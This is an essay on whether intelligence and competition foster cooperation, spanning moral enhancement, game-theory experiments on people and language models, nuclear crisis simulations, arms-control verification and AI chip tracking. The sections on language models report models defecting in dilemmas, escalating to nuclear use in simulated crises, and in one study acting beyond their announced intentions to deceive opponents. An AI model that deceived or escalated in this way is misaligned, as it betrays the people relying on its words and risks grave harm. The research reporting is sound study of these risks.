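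Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

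Whatever the courts decide, a company's refusal is weak protection for the public. Competition between AI companies weakened Anthropic's position because the Pentagon could turn to its rivals. Hegseth told Anthropic he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. That deal reportedly included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater".

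AI researchers are harder to replace, at least for now, and some at OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic. But neither they nor Anthropic's executives are accountable to the people a surveillance system would monitor. Congress is, and it could pass a law against mass surveillance or autonomous killing that would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

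## Whether greater intelligence brings greater cooperation

Laws, treaties and boycotts change what people gain or lose but leave their motives much the same. Some thinkers doubt that this can ever be enough, because they blame war and environmental damage on human minds that have not kept up with technology. Others hope that greater intelligence, in people or machines, will overcome rivalry by making clear what both sides would gain from cooperating. Experiments have tested this hope more directly than they have tested the first group's doubt.

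### Morals for groups of 150

In *Unfit for the future*, the philosophers Savulescu and Persson (2012) gave an evolutionary explanation for why morals lag behind science, as King had described. For most of human history, they argued, people lived in groups of no more than about 150, and their moral feelings suited that life. People care most about family and friends, mistrust strangers and think little about the distant future. They feel worse about causing harm than about failing to help, and less responsible for harm they cause as part of a crowd.

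Technology then increased people's power to harm more than their power to help, because it is easier to kill than to save a life. Billions of people now each add an imperceptible amount of carbon dioxide to the air. This mostly hurts strangers and people not yet born, and the old moral feelings do little to stop it.

Savulescu and Persson did not expect democracy to make up for this. Its defenders sometimes appeal to the jury theorem, which shows that a large electorate can be much wiser than its members. If each of 10,001 voters independently has a 51% chance of choosing the better policy, the majority will choose it about 98% of the time. But if a bias towards the near future lowers each voter's chance to 49%, the majority will choose the worse policy about 98% of the time. Real voters watch the same news and make the same mistakes, so both results are less certain than the theorem predicts.

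They concluded that moral education, which has had only modest success in more than two thousand years, needs help from biology. They wanted research into drugs, genetic changes and devices that might strengthen people's concern for strangers and future generations. They admitted that these methods might come too late, and that the people developing them would also need moral improvement.

One objection is that institutions have often restrained people without changing their motives. For example, governments and companies phased out CFCs largely out of self-interest. Climate change supports Savulescu and Persson's argument better, but even there, cheaper solar panels have helped more in the past decade than any known improvement in people's character.

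Rivalry would also make moral enhancement hard to start. Suppose the numbers in the prisoner's dilemma table are amounts instead of rankings. A state that values its rival's result more than half as much as its own will hold back whatever the rival does, so enough altruism on both sides would end the dilemma. But if only one side becomes altruistic, it gets 1 and its rival gets 4. Each government therefore has reason to wait for the other to go first.

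Stronger moral feelings might not extend to strangers either. In 2010 the psychologist Carsten De Dreu and colleagues gave men a nasal spray of oxytocin, a hormone that earlier studies had linked to trust. The men cooperated more with their own group and became more defensive towards a group that threatened it. Later researchers have questioned how reliable such studies are, but a drug that did increase loyalty in this way could make an arms race worse.

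### Krishnamurti on thought and the bomb

The Indian spiritual teacher Jiddu Krishnamurti blamed thinking itself for human conflict. At a December 1980 seminar in India, *Intelligence, Computers and the Mechanical Mind*, he argued that thought is as mechanical as a computer because it comes from memory, which comes from knowledge, which is always limited. Thought produced the atom bomb and war, he reasoned, so whatever could end the conflict must come from somewhere else. He called it intelligence or insight, and held that people cannot reach it by thinking.

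In *Is the Computer, or Is It Knowledge That's Destroying Us?*, Krishnamurti told a man who made computers and called the technology evil, "The machine is not destroying us. We are destroying ourselves." He expected computer scientists to succeed in copying thought, and to end up with a machine version of the human intelligence that is "capable of destroying the world".

Krishnamurti's argument depends heavily on how he defined intelligence. He granted that thought had produced good as well as evil, so the bomb's being a product of thought does not show that thought cannot control it. Stanislav Petrov used what Krishnamurti would have called mere thought to recognize a false missile alarm in 1983, and may have prevented a nuclear war.

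Krishnamurti's remedy is also hard to apply to rivals. The man questioning him at the 1980 seminar complained that his own understanding faded whenever he went away. Even if two rival leaders kept their understanding, each would need some way to know that the other had it. Krishnamurti had a stronger case when he doubted that more of the same cleverness would help people who were using it to win, and that doubt can be tested.

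### Sorting people by reasoning score

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) asked in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* whether groups of people who reason better also cooperate more. Students at the University of Warwick took a test that required completing visual patterns. Two days later they returned for a session with others who had similar scores, though nobody told them they had been grouped this way.

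For 45 minutes, participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with anonymous partners. After each round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner, and otherwise they moved on to someone new. If both players cooperated, each got 48 points. If both defected, each got 25. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other got 12.

At first the two groups cooperated about equally often. As the session went on, the high scorers' rate rose to between 80% and 90%, while the low scorers' stayed at about 40%.

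The payoffs help explain the gap. Defecting against a cooperative partner earns 2 extra points immediately. If the partner retaliates and both keep defecting, the defector earns 23 fewer points in each later round. With three more rounds to come on average, the defector gains 2 points and then loses about 69.

Low scorers were more likely to defect for the 2 extra points just after a round in which both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues compared this to "goal neglect", in which a person can state a rule but fails to act on it when it applies. Partners then retaliated, so small lapses led to a large difference in cooperation.

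Two other results support this explanation. In a stag hunt, which offers no such temptation, both groups soon learned to cooperate and kept doing so. The high scorers were also apparently no kinder. When asked afterwards, the two groups were about equally likely to say they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice.

The high scorers also cooperated little when cooperation was less worthwhile. With only a 50% chance of another round, both groups cooperated at similarly low rates, apart from one unusual session. Shorter games make trust riskier. If a partner either cooperates until betrayed or always defects, starting out cooperatively is the better choice when the chance of meeting the first kind is above 16% in the longer game and above 38% in the shorter one.

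The experiment also provides modest evidence against Savulescu and Persson's proposal. In other sessions, the economists sorted students by agreeableness or conscientiousness. These traits affected cooperation at first, but their effect faded as players gained experience, while the effect of reasoning ability grew. This suggests that players who keep getting exploited soon lose their good intentions. The evidence is only modest because ordinary differences among students are much smaller than the changes Savulescu and Persson had in mind.

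### Why a race is a harder test

Cheating in a race may gain a player much more than the 2 points it gains in the Warwick game. If defecting against a cooperator in that game brought 200 points instead of 50, the threat of retaliation would deter defection only if the chance of another round was above 87%. A winner that could dominate its rivals might also prevent them from retaliating. A very intelligent player in that position could correctly conclude that it should defect.

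After every round, the students also learned what their partners had done, while rival laboratories and governments may not find out for months. Their partners were mostly of similar intelligence, too. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because high scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. A country with a large lead in technology might likewise have less trust in the country behind it.

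States and companies are groups, and groups tend to compete harder against each other than individuals do. The psychologist Tim Wildschut and colleagues found this pattern in a 2003 review of 130 comparisons, which used games that mix common and opposing interests. One reason is that group members can give each other arguments for distrusting the other side.

### How conflict binds a group together

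Competition between groups can make people within each group more cooperative. Ido Erev and colleagues showed this in 1993 by paying people in Israel to pick oranges. When four pickers shared their pay equally, they picked about 30% less than when each was paid for their own oranges. Splitting the four into two competing pairs eliminated this drop, even though the members of each pair still shared their pay.

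War seems to have a similar effect. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), by Michal Bauer and colleagues, brings together nearly 20 studies covering more than 40 countries. People who had experienced more wartime violence were later more likely to join local groups, take part in community life and behave generously in experiments. In Sierra Leone, for example, people whose families had suffered more in the civil war were more likely to vote and attend community meetings.

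The people who stay after a war may differ from those who flee or die, and armed groups may target villages that were already well organized. Bauer and colleagues thought such differences were unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since it appeared in many countries and in studies that compared neighbours.

This generosity may extend only to people's own group. In 2014 Bauer and others published experiments with children in Georgia, soon after its 2008 war with Russia, and with adults in Sierra Leone. Those who had experienced more of their country's war between the ages of about 7 and 20 were more willing to share equally with their own group, but no more willing to share with outsiders. The 2016 review treats this difference as suggestive, because fewer studies had measured behaviour towards outsiders.

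Rivalry may help people on the same side build a bomb or a vaccine together while making it harder for them to reach an agreement with the other side. No comparable study has measured the effect of an arms race or an AI race, and people may react differently to a threat they only read about. But the findings fit Savulescu and Persson's account of human morals better than they fit the hope that cooperation, once learned, will spread to everyone.

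### "Calculated greed" in language models

Researchers can directly change how much a language model reasons, which they can't do with people. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models that answer immediately with related models that reason step by step first. Each model played a one-round prisoner's dilemma 100 times. In each game, a model could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who would receive 200.

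| Developer | Answers immediately | Cooperated | Reasons first | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 95% | o1 | 16% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | Flash Thinking | 3% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 3% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | The same, with extended thinking | 96% |

Models within a family differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o alone to isolate the effect of reasoning. In a public goods game, four players could each put 100 points into a pool, and the pooled points were doubled and divided equally among them. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered immediately and 33% of the time after 15 steps of reasoning.

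"Greed" is a harsh word for these choices. A player who contributes 100 points gets back only 50 of them, so in a single round, anyone who wants the most points should keep them. The instructions did not give the models a goal, but in one trial GPT-4o's reasoning steps included ensuring self-interest. The experiment may therefore show as much about which goal a model assumes as about reasoning itself.

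Reasoning did more harm when the game was repeated. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by exploiting it, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. In an arms race, too, one country can gain at another's expense while the group as a whole loses. However, the models did not know how many rounds there would be, or at first that there would be more than one, whereas the Warwick students knew the odds of another round from the start.

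In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy chose whether to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. Each copy ended the round with 52 tokens if all seven contributed everything, and with 40 if none contributed anything.

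Meta's Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people had contributed in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o contributed 13.7. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and its other reasoning models between 9.2 and 12.6. The people had punished more often than they rewarded, while all the models rewarded more often than they punished. Two of the reasoning models played only one full game each. Players' labels also changed every round, so no player could build a reputation, which is one of the main reasons a far-sighted player has to cooperate.

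### What models from 2025 and 2026 do

Among newer models, more reasoning does not consistently mean less cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, most lasting ten rounds. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Which company trained a model explained more of the variation than the model's size or reasoning ability did.

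Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's smaller models but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4, though, cooperated 48.4% of the time. Both companies' models became more capable over this period, so capability alone cannot explain the changes.

Some models behaved very differently in the tenth and last round, when nobody could punish them afterward. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro had cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds but never cooperated in the tenth. This matters for a race because the last round may decide the outcome.

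These comparisons are somewhat uneven because the most advanced models played mostly against fixed strategies, once per combination, while the cheaper ones also played against each other. But GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even right after its partner had cooperated, so uncooperative partners cannot explain its low rate.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that all six of the recent models it tested consistently defected in one-off dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned first. Models cooperated much more when they could sign contracts or hand their decision to a neutral mediator. Playing repeatedly also increased cooperation, but much less when partners kept changing than when they stayed the same.

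A small payment can be enough to make selfish players cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators might get 2 each, two defectors 1 each, and a lone defector 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 1.5, defecting against a cooperator brings 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector also brings 1.5, more than the 1 from defecting too. A selfish player will therefore cooperate whatever the other does.

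When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the highest-earning models became more common, these arrangements produced even more cooperation. So capable reasoners, like the Warwick students, can be good partners when they benefit from cooperating. But the experiment enforced every contract automatically. Nobody can do that for two nuclear powers, which is why the commitment problem is so hard to solve.

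Other models barely respond to the incentives. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing, as one would expect. Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions, and Phi cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one. A high cooperation rate doesn't show that such a model understands why cooperation works.

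Small changes in the information a model receives can also reverse its behaviour. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds models were shown. In one dilemma, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 100% of the time with no history, 0.2% with one round and 99.3% with three. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated almost every time, regardless of how much history it was given. Any one of these rates is therefore a poor guide to how the model would behave in a real negotiation.

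### Simulated nuclear crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, each control eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. The nations had 27 kinds of action available, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and tended to start arms races. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, however, and nuclear attacks were rare, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

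A short instruction can make a model much less likely to escalate a conflict. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. They added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting. Its average escalation score fell by 57%, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. They concluded that calls to restrict such uses of AI were premature. But they tested only one model, and their result also means that a careless or aggressive instruction might increase escalation by just as much.

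More capable models have not been reliably more peaceful. In the King's College London crisis simulations, described in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when the simulation's random accidents escalated attacks or threats that were already extreme.

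The models had eight options for conceding, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and never used any. When they de-escalated, they only reduced the violence. They also reasoned in detail about what their opponents believed. Claude often matched its actions to its words when little was at stake, then went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. Understanding an opponent can help a player cooperate, but here it also helped the models deceive.

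Deadlines greatly affected how GPT-5.2 played. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It lost all its open-ended games and won 75% of those with deadlines. A country that expects to lose a race by a certain date is under similar pressure. But Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

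The set-up probably encouraged aggression in other ways. The instructions described the leader of one of the two countries as tolerant of risk. Every game ended with a winner, either by a knockout or on the final balance between the two sides, so compromise may have had little appeal. No people played the same games, so it is hard to say whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been.

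Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked a broader set of questions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios about crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In a crisis, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for Zhipu's GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended use less than 2% of the time.

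These rates are much lower than in Payne's crises, where models faced an opponent over many turns. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Models often changed their answers when asked again, and gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 43% of the crisis questions.

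A model's caution in a crisis did not predict whether it would support arms control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using nuclear weapons, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. GLM refused 72% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69%.

Those refusals occurred partly because the models could only choose to cooperate or not. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of the arms-control questions and let the models propose something else, they did so in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions, as governments that sign arms-control treaties usually do.

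## Whether technology built under competition supplies remedies

A government that will limit its weapons only if its rival meets certain conditions needs a way to check that the rival is meeting them. During the Cold War, much of the equipment for checking came out of the rivalry itself. People who think competition helps to solve shared problems also point to cheap solar panels, and some expect AI to help opponents agree or to warn leaders against wars they would regret.

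### Counting missiles from orbit

The United States built spy satellites to count and locate Soviet missiles. Its CORONA satellites, which first succeeded in August 1960, dropped their film back to Earth in capsules. The pictures covered huge areas and showed objects as large as a building or a submarine. From 1963, GAMBIT satellites took sharper pictures of selected targets. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* quotes a 1968 intelligence report that the Soviet Union had established no new intercontinental missile complexes in the previous year. Analysts were confident that CORONA would have photographed any that existed.

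This confidence helped make possible SALT I, the 1972 agreements that limited missiles and missile defences. Both governments agreed to check compliance by "national technical means", a euphemism that mostly meant satellites, so neither had to admit inspectors. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

Satellite photographs of a silo cannot show how many warheads are inside the missile. Around 1970, the United States was starting to put several warheads on one missile, each with its own target, and officials discussed a ban on testing such missiles. A test would release several objects in space, but so did American spy satellites, which carried two or more film capsules. Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the satellites, could not find a difference between the two that was clear enough to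 write into a verifiable ban. SALT I did not limit the number of warheads per missile, and the United States and the Soviet Union both went on to add thousands. According to a declassified study released by the NRO, limits on the quality of weapons are usually harder to verify than limits on their number.

Negotiators also had to use satellites designed for military needs. In May 1969, NASA administrator Thomas Paine proposed a separate satellite system that would operate openly and only check treaty compliance. The government rejected the proposal and did not publicly confirm that it had spy satellites until 1978. But arms control also helped the military satellites. When the Nixon administration cancelled a new satellite called HEXAGON to save money, intelligence officials got it restored partly by showing that the American SALT proposals depended on it.

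### Listening for secret explosions

Military rivalry deserves only part of the credit for seismometers. Geologists already used them to study earthquakes. From 1959 the American government paid to improve them, largely because it was discussing a nuclear test ban and could not tell whether Moscow would keep one. The programme, Project Vela, put standard instruments in more than a hundred stations around the world. Their records also helped geologists establish that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates.

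An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other, so the two produce different mixtures of seismic waves. Researchers in Australia and at Los Alamos have built a statistical model based on this difference. The Royal Astronomical Society's *End of nuclear secrecy?* described underground tests as "99% detectable". But small explosions look more like earthquakes than large ones do, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

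The CTBTO (2026), which monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, says its network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. A country can try to hide a smaller test by setting it off in a large cavity, which muffles the seismic waves. In February 2026 the United States accused China of having done this on 22 June 2020 (Piotrowski, 2026, *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*).

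The network had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, but they were so far below its threshold that CTBTO (2026) could not determine their cause. Inspectors might find the cause by visiting the site, but the treaty allows such visits only once it is in force. For that, nine more countries must ratify it, including the United States and China.

An earthquake can also hide a small test. The Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025) reports that a detector's success rate for spotting a 1.7-ton explosion fell from 97% to 37% when an earthquake occurred within about 250 kilometres of the explosion and shortly before or after it. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US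 says it conducted experiment* (2026). Failing to detect some tests this small is tolerable for some purposes, since a country would find it hard to develop a new hydrogen bomb using only such tests.

### Checking limits on AI

AI has a similar gap between number and quality, because counting chips is easier than knowing what they are computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines whether inspectors could find hidden data centres, measuring the centres' size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

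| Chips (H100 equivalents) | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container |

In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Researchers have also used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think they could trace all but about a million of the rest. They could not rule out a facility with as many as 100,000 H100 equivalents if a government were actively hiding it.

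New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the memory they need. Rivalry may make tracking harder, though, because American export controls have given China a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

The same controls are also producing tools for tracking chips. Smugglers may have taken more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Tavenner interviewed one of three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who had compared ways of locating chips and considered only physical inspection and "pinging" good enough. In pinging, a trusted server times how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return. Nothing travels faster than light, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds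 shows that the chip is within 600 kilometres. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem nearer only by stealing the secret code that identifies it.

In December 2026 Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its software to verify their chips' locations for US Commerce Department audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's trade association had called the tracking rules in a bill before Congress "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia had privately told him it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If he is right, the main obstacle to tracking chips is not technical.

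However, a tool that one government uses to police another is an awkward basis for an agreement between them. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its chips. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't show whether a company is using it to train a forbidden model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposed six methods for checking whether states comply with such agreements. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. States could start using them fairly quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The other three rely on security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues expected that cheats could get around these until researchers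 made substantial progress.

Inspectors could check whether a data centre followed the rules by examining only a sample of its work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices on the network record evidence of each job, and a trusted computer later repeats a random sample to see whether the results match. If 1% of the recorded jobs broke the rules, repeating a random 100 jobs would catch at least one violation about 63% of the time, and repeating 500 would catch one more than 99% of the time. This works only for jobs that the devices record, so inspectors would still have to find hidden chips by other means.

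The inspected country would also want to protect its secrets. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) described a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined ran agreed code on private data without revealing the data to one another. Harack thought companies could use this method widely now, but doubted that it would withstand a serious attack by the United States or China. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's own pilot, which has recording devices on a single rack of chips. So governments can already find large data centres and question the people who work in them, but cannot yet reliably check what a hostile great power is training there.

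### Cheap panels and batteries

Solar cells got an early boost from the space race. In March 1958, five months after Sputnik, the United States launched Vanguard 1, the first satellite to use them. Solar cells were then far too expensive for most uses on the ground. In 2019 dollars, a solar panel cost about $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019. By 2024 some Chinese panels sold for around $0.10 a watt. McKerracher's *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* reports that battery packs for cars and power grids cost $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $108 in 2025, a fall of 93% after inflation.

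Most of the fall in solar prices came from mass production, which needed customers before panels were cheap. Germany created many of those customers with a law passed in 2000 that guaranteed a high price for solar electricity. The law's supporters wanted to replace coal and nuclear power, not to beat a foreign rival. Chinese companies expanded to serve that market, with generous help from national and local governments, which did want to lead a new industry. China now has more than 80% of the world's capacity at every stage of making solar panels.

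Competition among Chinese companies then pushed prices down further. Chinese factories made more than twice as many cells for grid batteries in 2025 as the world installed, and the average price of a grid battery pack fell by 45% in a year. McKerracher argued that manufacturers were not simply sacrificing profits, because margins fell only slightly in early 2025 and the industry had also become more efficient. In China, electric cars now cost no more than petrol cars in almost every category.

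Clean energy technologies have had a large effect on emissions, mostly by slowing their growth. The International Energy Agency found that global energy-related carbon dioxide emissions rose by about 900 million tonnes between 2019 and 2023. It estimated that the rise would have been about three times as large without the growth of solar, wind, nuclear power, electric cars and heat pumps. Competition does not account for all of this difference, since governments subsidized these technologies and some people would have bought them even at higher prices.

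Rivalry between states has also made clean technology more expensive outside China. In 2024 the United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100% and on Chinese solar cells to 50%, and the European Union added up to 35% to its existing tariff on the cars. Battery packs cost 44% more in North America than in China in 2025, and 56% more in Europe, although tariffs explain only part of this. EVMagz reports that the research firm BloombergNEF expected pack prices to fall by only 3% in 2026, partly because of rising tariffs. John Helveston and colleagues estimated in 2022 that global trade in solar panels had saved American, German and Chinese buyers $67 billion between 2008 and 2020. They projected that panels would cost 20–25% more in 2030 if each country insisted on making its own.

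Some of these barriers have other purposes. A 2021 American law bans goods from China's Xinjiang region unless the importer can show they were made without forced labour. The region produced about 45% of the world's solar-grade silicon in 2020, and researchers at Sheffield Hallam University linked much of the industry there to the forced labour of Uyghurs. Competition on price gives manufacturers little reason to avoid such labour, so part of a remedy for climate change has come from a serious injustice.

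### An AI mediator

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of the "Habermas Machine", an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in Britain were placed in small groups, and each person wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how much each person would agree with them. Each group ranked the most promising drafts and criticized the winner, which the machine then revised.

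More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. When they compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators, about 56% preferred the machine's. The mediators were other participants, who received a bonus for doing the job well, so the result doesn't show that the machine can outperform a professional. People's views within groups also moved closer together, and a more representative sample of the British population gave similar results.

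Critics doubt that agreement is the right target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection from the scholar Volpe that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), the machine also gives participants no information about the question, so a group can agree on something false. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people must still find time to read and write, however fast the mediator works. It explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them, which would save time but might leave people less committed to the result.

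*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that mediators could seek a more modest kind of common ground, made up of statements that people accept for the sake of discussion without deeply believing them. A mediator can use these statements to show where people really disagree, and leave them to vote or negotiate over those disagreements.

Negotiators for rival states would be harder to help than members of the British public, who had little reason to misstate their views. A diplomat who knows that the machine is designed to find a statement everyone will accept can exaggerate his objections to shift the statement in his favor. The machine also cannot make anyone keep a promise. For example, the merchants of Birmingham, Alabama, might have endorsed a fair-sounding statement about their racial signs and still left the signs up.

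### Forecasts that rivals might not believe

Better forecasts could prevent wars that begin because both sides expect to win. In Fearon's example, two sides dispute $100 and war costs each of them $20, so each side values war at $100 times its estimated chance of winning, minus $20. They can find a bargain as long as their estimates add up to less than 140%. Two equally strong states that each put their chance of winning at 75% can't find one. If a better forecast lowered both estimates to 69%, they could, even though each would still be far too confident.

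AI systems have become much better at forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of its best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. In spring 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. On questions from May to August 2026 they led by 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before. In the spring contest, a bot run by Metaculus had come 33rd against 1,130 people, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

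A second comparison, in Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, supports the same conclusion. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. However, for some questions ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested, human or AI, clearly beat that price. An AI that mostly repeats a good market price would be much less useful in a secret crisis, when there is no market to copy.

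Each side in a crisis hides the facts that matter most. An AI forecasting a war without information about a state's secret weapons will misjudge that state's strength, but a state that reveals the weapons to correct the forecast may lose the advantage they gave it. If one government sends its rival a forecast that the rival would lose, the rival will suspect a bluff. A forecast from a body that neither side controls would be more credible, but such a body would know fewer secrets.

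Even friendly governments may not believe an accurate warning. In the months before February 2022, American officials shared intelligence that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Several European governments doubted it, and Ukraine's leaders played down the danger in public. Russia's leaders apparently expected to take Kyiv within days. They already had advisers who could have told them otherwise, and leaders could just as easily ignore an AI system or have it trained to please them. Better forecasts also would not prevent wars that start from a commitment problem, where the sides cannot trust each other to keep an agreement.

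### Speeding up protective technologies

Some of these remedies appeared partly by luck, and differential technological development is a proposal to produce them on purpose. Nick Bostrom described the idea in his book *Superintelligence*, according to *Differential technology development*, a post by researchers who later developed it. People usually use it to argue for speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. The resulting paper, also titled *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues), focuses on the order in which technologies arrive. A protective technology can reduce the danger from another technology, as a vaccine does, or be a safer substitute, as a solar panel is for a coal plant.

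The main objection is that many tools serve both purposes. Suppose that, at the current pace of research, a new weapon is 10 years away and the defence against it is 16.

| Effect on research | Weapon arrives | Defence arrives | Years without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 10 | Year 16 | 6 |
| Both twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 |
| Defence twice as fast, weapon 25% faster | Year 8 | Year 8 | 0 |
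| Only the weapon twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 16 | 11 |

The third row shows that a tool useful for both attack and defence can still be worth developing if it helps defence much more. The second row gives some support for speeding everything up, because doing so shortens the unprotected period. But the weapon also arrives five years sooner, which leaves less time to agree on rules for it. Nobody knows these numbers in advance, which makes such judgements hard.

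The remedies above vary a great deal by this standard. Solar panels and seismometers are hard to turn into weapons. Satellites that count missiles can also help a government target them, and satellites that found every launcher would encourage a first strike. A model that predicts which statements people will endorse would help a propagandist, and a good forecast can help an aggressor choose when to attack. Baker and colleagues warned that even verification could expose secrets and concentrate power.

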